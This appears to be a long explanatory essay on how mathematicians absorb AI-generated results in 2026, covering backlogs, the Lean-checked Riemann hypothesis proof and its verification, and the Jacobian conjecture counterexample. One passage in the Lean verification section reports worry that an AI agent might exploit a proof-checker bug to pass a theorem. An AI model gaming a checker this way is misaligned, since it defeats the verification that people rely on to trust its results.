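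That is one very gifted reader's experience, and plenty of others may have given up on Bourgain. Tao's claim would be fairly easy to test by giving students rough and smooth versions of the same proof and seeing who can use the idea afterwards. An AI system could also restore some of the useful roughness by marking the hardest step and describing what it tried first, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For now, most AI-written proofs have a different fault. Tao finds that they give too much space to trivial points and too little to new ones, which makes them harder to read without teaching readers anything.

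### How quickly the backlog grows

Mathematicians could have eventually caught up with October's 372 results if no more had followed. At a hypothetical rate of 20 results a month, they would have finished in about 19 months. But on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same major conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic had just proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

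Suppose next that AI systems produce $a$ results a month, that people digest $u$ a month, and that $a$ is larger than $u$. After $t$ months the backlog is

$$B(t)=(a-u)\,t$$

With 100 results arriving each month and 20 digested, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 1,920 after two years. If people take the results in order, they will need eight more years to reach the newest one. Still, the share they digest stays the same, at one in five of the results that arrive.

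If arrivals instead start at the same 100 a month but double every six months, then after $n$ half-years $600\,(2^n-1)$ results have arrived and people have digested $120n$ of them.

| Time since start | Backlog, constant arrivals | Share digested | Backlog, doubling arrivals | Share digested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 480 | 20% | 480 | 20% |
| 12 months | 960 | 20% | 1,560 | 13% |
| 18 months | 1,440 | 20% | 3,840 | 9% |
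| 24 months | 1,920 | 20% | 8,520 | 5% |

At the end of the second year of doubling, the newest result would wait more than 35 years for mathematicians to learn it. Learning results twice as fast would gain them only six months, after which new results would outnumber the ones they learn by the same factor as before. To keep up, they would have to double their speed every six months.

Selection makes a much bigger difference. If only one result in twenty is important enough for people to digest, constant arrivals bring five important results a month, and people who can digest 20 a month have no backlog. If arrivals double every half-year, there are 30 important results in the first half-year, then 60, 120 and 240. People can digest 120 per half-year, so they keep up for 18 months and then fall behind.

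Selecting the important results also takes work. If judging whether a result is important takes a twentieth of the effort of digesting it, sorting all the results takes as much work as digesting the one in twenty that pass. That doubles the total work, so if the number of new results keeps doubling, people fall behind after 12 months instead of 18. An AI system could do the sorting, but then people would rely on its judgement about what deserves their attention.

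How long mathematicians would need to understand the October results depends on which ones they select. Leech and colleagues found that the results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked highest, and at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. At 20 a month, mathematicians could digest those 90 in four and a half months if they were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful because the most important proofs may well be among the longest. Results also depend on one another. The 62-page paper on equations relies on two others from the release, so anyone who selects it will have to understand those as well.

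### Unexplained results as debt

Three weeks before the release, the mathematician Henry Cohn published *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), which applies a programming concept to AI-generated proofs. Technical debt is the work programmers leave for somebody to do later when they take a shortcut in their code. Cohn argues that the main value of a solution is the understanding it gives people, and that most of the work of spreading that understanding comes after the discovery.

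Mathematicians publish lists of open problems as invitations. Anyone who takes up a problem gets guidance from the community and in return helps others understand the solution. Cohn had tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he was glad she did because her solution opened up new work he could contribute to. AI systems also work on open problems, but they often produce what Cohn calls "math slop", a messy and poorly motivated calculation that may be correct and may even contain an important new idea. Somebody then has to go through it carefully. This is unpleasant work, and mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it.

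A poor proof can also be worse for understanding than an open problem, because people have less reason to look for a better solution once a company has announced one. DeMillo and Lipton report that Tao worries that undigested machine solutions discourage people from exploring more insightful routes.

The comparison with debt works best where results depend on one another. OpenAI's sign error invalidated three papers because two of them used a construction from the third. Somebody noticed the error within a day. If dozens of later papers had relied on that construction before anyone read it closely, the repair would have taken much more work. A Lean proof protects against this kind of failure, but it doesn't show a researcher how to adapt the argument to a new problem.

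The comparison is weaker for an obscure theorem that nobody builds on, since such a theorem causes no trouble. If next year's models explain proofs much better than this year's, mathematicians who wait may also have less work to do to clear the debt.

DeMillo and Lipton go further than Cohn. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and using it. They now maintain that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof, and that a paper is practically useless if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from it. This is too strong, because people can use a counterexample without understanding how the model found it, and about a fifth of the problems in the release ended in counterexamples. One of the papers shows that Borsuk's conjecture, about cutting a shape into smaller pieces, fails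 in nine dimensions, so mathematicians can stop trying to prove it for that case.

### Replies to the worry about backlogs

Most results need only a few readers. DeMillo and Lipton count seventeen branches of mathematics in the release, an average of about 22 problems per branch. Specialists in different branches can work at the same time, and nobody has to understand all 372 problems. DeMillo and Lipton also give a reason to leave many of them unread, arguing that posting a paper doesn't oblige anyone to study it and that whoever produces a result must show why it matters.

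This makes the backlog look more manageable, but the few readers need the right expertise. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Cohn argues that even if the proof is valid, it has had little of the hoped-for impact because the wider community has been unable to follow it. In a narrow field, the same three or four experts may have to read every important paper.

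Mochizuki worked without AI, so his case also supports another reply, that mathematics had backlogs long before these models. Tao agrees, noting that the literature was already growing, major proofs were getting longer and more specialised, and journals were struggling to find referees. But if mathematicians were already behind on one another's papers, they have little time to spare for a model's. In the illustration above, their 20 results a month would have to include human work too.

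The most promising reply is that AI can rewrite its own papers. Gasarch reports that Fortnow, who writes a blog with him, asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games paper and got one. Gasarch asks why OpenAI hadn't done the same before publishing. He also jokingly implies that many mathematicians write up their proofs badly too.

Other evidence suggests that AI can write acceptable mathematics. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, had experts referee the answers for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one system produced an answer that needed at most minor revisions. Mathematicians had already solved those problems, so they were probably easier to explain than the Unique Games Conjecture.

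One rewritten paper is an anecdote, and Gasarch doesn't say how much faster anyone understood the new version. If rewriting halved the time readers need, they could understand twice as many papers. That would be a large and lasting gain if papers arrived at a constant rate, but if the rate doubled every six months, it would offset only six months of growth. An expert would also still have to check that the clearer version hasn't dropped a difficult step, and may run into the excessive smoothness that worries Tao.

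Slow reading holds back mathematicians who want to use these results themselves, but an AI system can build on them straight away. Within the release, four of the model's other papers already cite its 199-page paper on the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical applications for any of the results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that applications would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, though he allows that people might be happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well.

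## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machines before anyone understood it

October's papers were hard to absorb because there were so many. In November 2026 the difficulty was a single proof that was too long for anyone to read. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct, but two weeks later they could explain only part of it.

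### The hypothesis in plain words

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how regularly prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 occur among the whole numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an easy version. If each whole number $x$ had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, independently of the others, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, we could predict roughly how many primes there are up to any number $n$. If the hypothesis is true, the real count never differs from this prediction by much more than $\sqrt n$. Up to one million, the prediction is about 78,627 and the real count is 78,498. The difference is 129, compared with a square root of 1,000.

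Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For $s$ greater than 1 this is the sum $\zeta(s)=1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, and they extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2,-4,-6,\dots,\ \text{ then the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac12$$

If a zero had a larger real part $\beta$, the count of primes could be off by roughly $n^\beta$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the error could be about 16 times $\sqrt n$ when $n$ is a trillion.

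### A proof with no paper

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. He had found the proof with Claude, and it also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) gives the archive's size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines.

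Alpöge published no explanation of the argument. He wrote that he had not yet mastered all the surrounding mathematics and that it seemed wrong to post an enormous document nobody could read. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to make similar admissions when no human can explain a result.

Alpöge had nonetheless guided Claude for months, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had seen that two ideas from a simpler problem might combine, and he steered the work to the right setting, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So even the person who knew the proof best understood its plan better than its details.

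Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all the code by that afternoon. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof usually takes months because referees have to understand the argument first, but this proof was checked before anyone understood it.

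### The four checks

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions on Xena to settle about any AI-generated Lean code. The joint statement goes through all four.

People first have to compare the formal statement with the theorem as mathematicians understand it. Buzzard gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n$ at least 3. This version is false, even though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was fairly easy because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined.

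Somebody then has to compile the code, which means running every file through Lean without errors. This took about 21 hours on a high-end cloud machine, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Dozens of people did it and all got the same exported file, which lists every logical step.

Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing, because it can redefine its own terms. If one file defined "RiemannHypothesis" to mean "1 = 1", the rest of the code could prove it in one line. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that the archive proves exactly that statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also listed every assumption behind the theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

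A false proof could still get through if there were a bug in the kernel, the fairly small program Lean relies on to check each step. Aaronson notes that past kernel bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Lean's developers published accounts of newly discovered bugs on 1 and 24 August 2026. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few such bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent given a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

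The usual safeguard is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner had just finished one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under Breitner's close supervision, and that Lean's official kernel then checked the proof. Claude therefore helped build one of the programs that certified its own theorem, and con-leche's guarantee depends partly on the kernel that con-leche is supposed to back up. De Moura, who created Lean, adds that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs.

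These weaknesses are less serious because con-leche was not the only other checker. The older checker nanoda, written by a different programmer, also accepted the whole proof, in just under 28 minutes. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each of them.

Some runs were inconclusive at first. The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and passed them once he raised the limit.

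J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some of the conditions it uses are true of everything. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof? (2026)* responds with an independent build and an audit of what the theorems depend on. A trivially true condition can make a step in a proof pointless, but it can't make the conclusion false, because the conclusion uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step leading to it.

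The safeguard may become harder to apply. De Moura knows of a Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries with over a billion. He writes that the current way of using outside checkers won't work for code of that size.

### What people still have to read

People can trust this result without reading 17 million lines, but someone has to read about twenty. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what goes wrong when clauses are removed from those lines one at a time.

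One clause excludes $s=1$. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one, about −0.977. The formal statement that the mathematician David Loeffler first announced lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, $s=1$ would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

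The statements about L-functions were not in Mathlib, so they had received less scrutiny. One of them covers zeros with real part greater than 0 and less than 1. If "greater than 0" became "at least 0", the statement would be false, because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. A programmer who knew Lean but not number theory would probably miss the error.

The twenty lines also depend on other definitions. Sutherland exported the five statements with everything in Mathlib that they rest on, and the resulting file contains 51,692 declarations (definitions and proved facts). People mostly trust these because experts reviewed them and many others have used them since.

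So people can rely on the theorem without understanding the proof, as long as they understand the statement, trust or examine the definitions it uses, and know roughly what the checkers guarantee. A number theorist could probably do all three in a day or two.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected that others would simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately". It took five days.

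Volunteers first tried deleting what the proof didn't need. One project removed whatever the final theorem never used, but Jay reports that this cut only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. A larger effort cut about a fifth. The proof had little obvious waste. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that every file except the last is used by at least one other file. According to Jay, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs, many of which Lean's library lacked.

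On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems under the name *grh-lean*. He produced it with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all the code. It has a compact edition and a longer one for people to read. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which traces definitions and theorems through three versions of the proof, quotes Sernau's description of *grh-lean* as "a rewriting".

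Sernau gave only a brief account of the method. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then condensed it again. Suppose one file contains a laborious proof that a quantity is below 10, and a distant file uses only the fact that it is below 100. Someone who works on one file at a time won't notice, but once the two steps are side by side, a crude one-line estimate can replace the careful one. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

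Published line counts differ, mainly because some people count every line and others leave out comments and blank lines.

| Version | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release, 20 November | 17,374,215 | about 15 million |
| Volunteers' trimmed version, 26 November | 13,737,791 | not available |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |

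Sernau gives the figure of 15 million, which probably counts only code, as his 76,000 does. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) gives the trimmed total and puts the original at 17,507,967 lines, less than 1% above the other count. News reports of a 99.56% cut compare all the lines of the original with only the code in the compact edition. Counted consistently, the proof shrank by a factor of about 150 or 200, depending on which lines are included, not 230.

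Alpöge's note put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, and several reports repeated this. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted on 23 November that the number was a joke and that he had made the document as long as he could. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would still need about five years to read it full-time. If a journal had insisted on a written explanation, Alpöge could have met the demand with 60,000 pages that taught nobody anything, and the learnability requirement would have become a pretext.

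The length of the original was therefore very weak evidence of whether people could ever understand the proof. Mathematicians have understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, yet de Moura notes that Anthropic's Lean version has more than 13 million lines. Much of the Riemann proof's opacity came from nobody having tidied it, and by 25 November it was clear that more than 99% of the code was unnecessary. Five days earlier, on 20 November, somebody might reasonably have concluded that the proof was beyond human understanding and that a strict learnability requirement would exclude it for good.

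But people don't necessarily understand a proof because it has been shortened. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because readers need steps and explanations that a checker doesn't. When Sernau posted the two editions, no mathematician had read the proof through. While simplifying it, volunteers merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, with a peak of 460 an hour, or about one every eight seconds. Nobody can review changes that fast, so people were relying on Lean to check the simplifications as well as the original proof.

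Progress then slowed. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, reports that more than 2,000 further changes reduced the number of declarations behind the final theorem by only 1.5%. He thinks the next big reduction will need a larger step. Jay quotes an outside developer whose attempt suggests that such a step is possible. The developer reports having rebuilt about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription, by the time Anthropic published.

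### What mathematicians could explain by early December

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of the mathematics department at Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist. A specialist could therefore lecture on the proof eleven days after its release. Written accounts from the same fortnight show more clearly how much of it people could follow.

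*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps. The estimate concerns a running total in which each prime has a certain weight. It shows that the total stays below a ceiling of just over $x^{1/2}$ for every $x$ in certain long ranges, which occur arbitrarily far out. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the total would exceed this ceiling somewhere in those ranges, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes every zero with real part above ½. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so none of these can have real part below ½ either.

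The estimate is the hard part, but anyone who accepts it can follow the rest. It depends on long chains of "theta lifts", operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one mathematical setting to another. Each chain has about $\sqrt x$ lifts, or about a thousand when $x$ is a million. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge thought it would astonish other mathematicians.

Neither of two attempts to explain the proof to people fully derives this estimate. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with Claude and two other AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the smaller estimates from published theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026),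 in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a shorter derivation, dated 2 December, and states in the abstract that it doesn't derive the arithmetic bound. So by early December people could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still largely relied on Lean for the estimate itself.

The proof also draws on many different areas, so explaining it will probably take several kinds of specialist. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five proofs in Lean, three of them by humans. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over about 12 of 35 fields, more than any other proof's, and 29% of the links between steps crossed from one field to another. These figures are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and software assigned the steps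 to fields largely from file names.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results that appeared on 20 November by how far people had digested them. A readable proof about idealised fluids came first. A proof about more realistic fluids came second, because its strategy was clear but the paper still needed to be written properly. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author about it.

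### Whether an unexplained proof is enough

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should want more from a proof than correctness. For most of history, they write, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and they could pass those ideas on. Others could believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they could check the proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede propose that people must be able to understand a proof, share it, and gain insight from it. Alpöge's 17 million lines clearly don't meet that standard.

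Part of this disagreement is about the word "proof". If people agree that the theorem is true and that nobody can fully explain it, what they call the code doesn't much matter. The more important claim is that belief based on a machine's check is worse than belief based on understanding. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman defends a version of this claim in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts about OpenAI's October papers, written a week before the Riemann release. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

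Friedman's reason is that mathematicians learn by doubting. He borrows an example from the writer David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. If you try to picture a line that crosses it three times, your failure convinces you that the claim is true and gives you a sense of why. Someone who only hears that a computer has checked the claim misses this. Lean rejects any step without a justification, which is a kind of doubt, but the reader learns nothing from that process.

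This seems right about learning, but weaker as an objection to relying on the theorem. Mathematicians already use results from outside their own fields on other people's word, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Lean is also an unusually good authority, because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can download the exported proof and run it through a checker of their choice.

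Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, a leading number theorist, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Conrad's months of reading had not settled the question, which Alpöge's unreadable proof settled in a day.

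Aaronson also puts certainty first, though he wants understanding as much as the critics do. On the day of the release, he bet that the proof would stand because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. That record covered only months, but checks the next day supported his prediction. He wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

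The best reason to accept the theorem before then is that people can use it without knowing why it is true. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it never gives a wrong answer if the generalized hypothesis holds. That condition is now met, so it would be strange to keep treating Miller's result as uncertain until somebody can explain theta lifts.

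People who want to extend the method are worse off. Alpöge expects it to prove an even more general hypothesis, but a mathematician trying this without an AI system would need to understand the estimate. Until someone explains the estimate, the proof has what Cohn calls technical debt.

People may take longer to understand the proofs of other theorems. Within two weeks, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had received thousands of code changes, a rewrite by the company behind the model and two attempts at an explanation. Most of OpenAI's October results got far less attention, although many have Lean proofs too. It is unclear how much people have learned even from the Riemann proof, since AI systems wrote the shorter version and helped write Rubinstein's guide. A mathematician using the new ideas to prove something else would be better evidence of understanding.

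### When there is no precise statement to check

Accepting verified but opaque results works best when the statement is short and its definitions are familiar. Some statements in pure mathematics already don't meet these conditions. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to its statement, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proved it. The proof is real evidence because a mistaken definition will often make a true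 theorem false and therefore unprovable, but a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove.

A written explanation may also differ from the argument a machine checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluids doesn't match the written proof. Anyone who studied the written proof would learn an argument that Lean had never verified. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof, but it could arise as others write explanations of his machine-checked proof.

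Proof checkers can't determine which definitions are best, either. Dehaye describes a disagreement over a convention in the shortened Riemann proof, in which the Lean community was about to follow historical precedent and other mathematicians might prefer something else. Lean would accept a correct proof under either convention, so people have to choose, and they can't choose well without understanding what the definition is for.

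Outside mathematics it is often harder to say exactly what to prove. An engineer can state precisely that a lift's doors must never open while it is moving, and a computer may be able to prove that the control software obeys this. "Passengers will be safe" cannot be stated as precisely. Somebody has to decide which dangers to include, and if they forget power cuts, passengers may still get stuck even though the proof is valid.

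## Short proofs, long proofs and the limits of what people can learn

The Riemann proof was shortened so quickly that its original length couldn't establish whether there is a permanent limit to what people can learn. Such a limit would require results that people could never understand, however long they studied them and however well somebody rewrote them. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which an AI model helped to find in July 2026, is far from being such a result. Although the question had been open for 87 years, a student can check the counterexample in an afternoon.

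### A counterexample in three lines

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume around a point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places, so it can be undone nearby. The conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map. This is easy to prove for a single number, because only straight lines have a constant slope, and $(x-2)/3$ undoes $3x+2$.

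Levent Alpöge, who posted the Riemann proof four months later, announced on social media that the conjecture was false, in the words that give Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the three inputs, the outputs are

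$$\begin{aligned}F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{aligned}$$

A reader has two things to check. The determinant takes nine derivatives and some patient expansion, after which everything cancels except −2. The other check needs only fractions. At the point $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$, $xy$ is $-\tfrac32$ and $1+xy$ is $-\tfrac12$, so

$$\begin{aligned}F_1&=-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}2+\tfrac94\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac9{16}=-\tfrac14\\ F_2&=-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}8-\tfrac{27}8=0\\ F_3&=2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}2=0\end{aligned}$$

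The map also sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. No map can send one point back to three places, so this map has no inverse. Ramos and colleagues also verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more numbers, but it remains open for two.

### What Tao's explanation adds

Someone who has done this arithmetic knows that the conjecture is false but not why. The map even looks miraculous, because its determinant could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. Tao compares this number with the 120 coefficients of a polynomial of degree seven in three variables. The map consists of three polynomials, so it has at most 360 coefficients to adjust, far fewer than the 1,329 conditions. Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the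 map by brute force.

In the rest of the post, on his blog What's new, Tao rebuilds the map from a familiar operation, multiplying polynomials. A linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can be split back into such a pair in three ways, by taking out any one of the factors. In Tao's construction, each point $(x,y,z)$ represents one such split, with linear factor $xs+(1+xy)t$, and the map multiplies the two factors together. The three points above represent the three ways to split the cubic $s^2t-\tfrac14t^3$.

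| Point | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ | $t$ | $s^2-\tfrac14t^2$ |
| $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ | $s-\tfrac12t$ | $t\,(s+\tfrac12t)$ |
| $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ | $-(s+\tfrac12t)$ | $-t\,(s-\tfrac12t)$ |

The ambiguity disappears when the cubic changes only very slightly, because its factors also change very slightly and anyone who knew which one was the linear factor can still pick it out. This always works because Tao allows only splits in which the linear factor differs from both factors of the quadratic. The map can therefore be undone near every point but not as a whole.

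These splits form a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that if he keeps only the cubics in which $s^2t$ has coefficient 1, polynomial formulas can straighten the shape out completely. He admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for this, so his explanation is incomplete, but it leaves a reader who follows it with one main surprise instead of more than a thousand.

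Other mathematicians soon used the ideas, which is better evidence of learning than a correct summary would be. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) starts from a geometric explanation that David Speyer gave four days after the announcement. Gao extends it to every dimension above two and shows that the number of points sharing a typical image can be made as large as desired.

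Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how somebody could have found the example without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that $F_3$ has $x$ as a factor, which can't happen in a map that a polynomial map can undo. He picks a similar but simpler third component, $x+x^2y+x^3z$, and looks for the other two. By making the simplest choice at each step, he arrives at Alpöge's map up to a change of variables. The algebra is elementary, but he had the benefit of hindsight. He knew that an example existed and what its third component looked like, and even then he first thought that a closely related idea was too much to hope for.

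The Jacobian conjecture took 87 years to refute, and Tao's explanation appeared two days after the refutation. So a result can be very hard to find but quick to learn. But a counterexample is a favourable case, because a single object settles the question and people can study it in detail. A proof that something never happens has to rule out every case, and there may be many.

### What people have learned from very long proofs

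The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring regions must differ in colour. Known proofs rely on arrangements of regions that a smallest counterexample couldn't contain. The simplest is a region with three neighbours, because once the rest of the map is coloured, at least one of the four colours is left for that region. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to complete a proof with a long list of such arrangements. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls that no mathematician could realistically have gone through its cases in the ordinary way.

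Fifty years after the four color theorem was first proved, every known correct proof still needs a computer. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each proof's list of reducible configurations.

| Proof | Arrangements | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 | The first correct proof |
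| Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, 1997 | 633 | A simpler proof, and a way to colour $n$ regions in about $n^2$ steps |
| Steinberger, 2010 | 2,822 | A proof that needs only one simple type of arrangement |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | more than 8,200 | A way to colour $n$ regions in about $n\log n$ steps |

For a million regions, the latest method needs about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Although the newest list is the longest, mathematicians learned something new from it. Earlier proofs concentrated on places where regions have few neighbours, but Inoue and colleagues found that usable arrangements also occur in "flat" areas, where every region has six neighbours, and that a large map contains many such arrangements. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the team is now applying this to maps on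 other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

So people understand the plan of the proof and why a finite search is enough, but they don't understand the search in detail. Inoue and colleagues write that "no human needs to look at our configurations". Whether this amounts to understanding the theorem is a matter of taste. Thomas's older survey, *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, describes the theorem as not yet fully understood. Carsten Thomassen, who helped write the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

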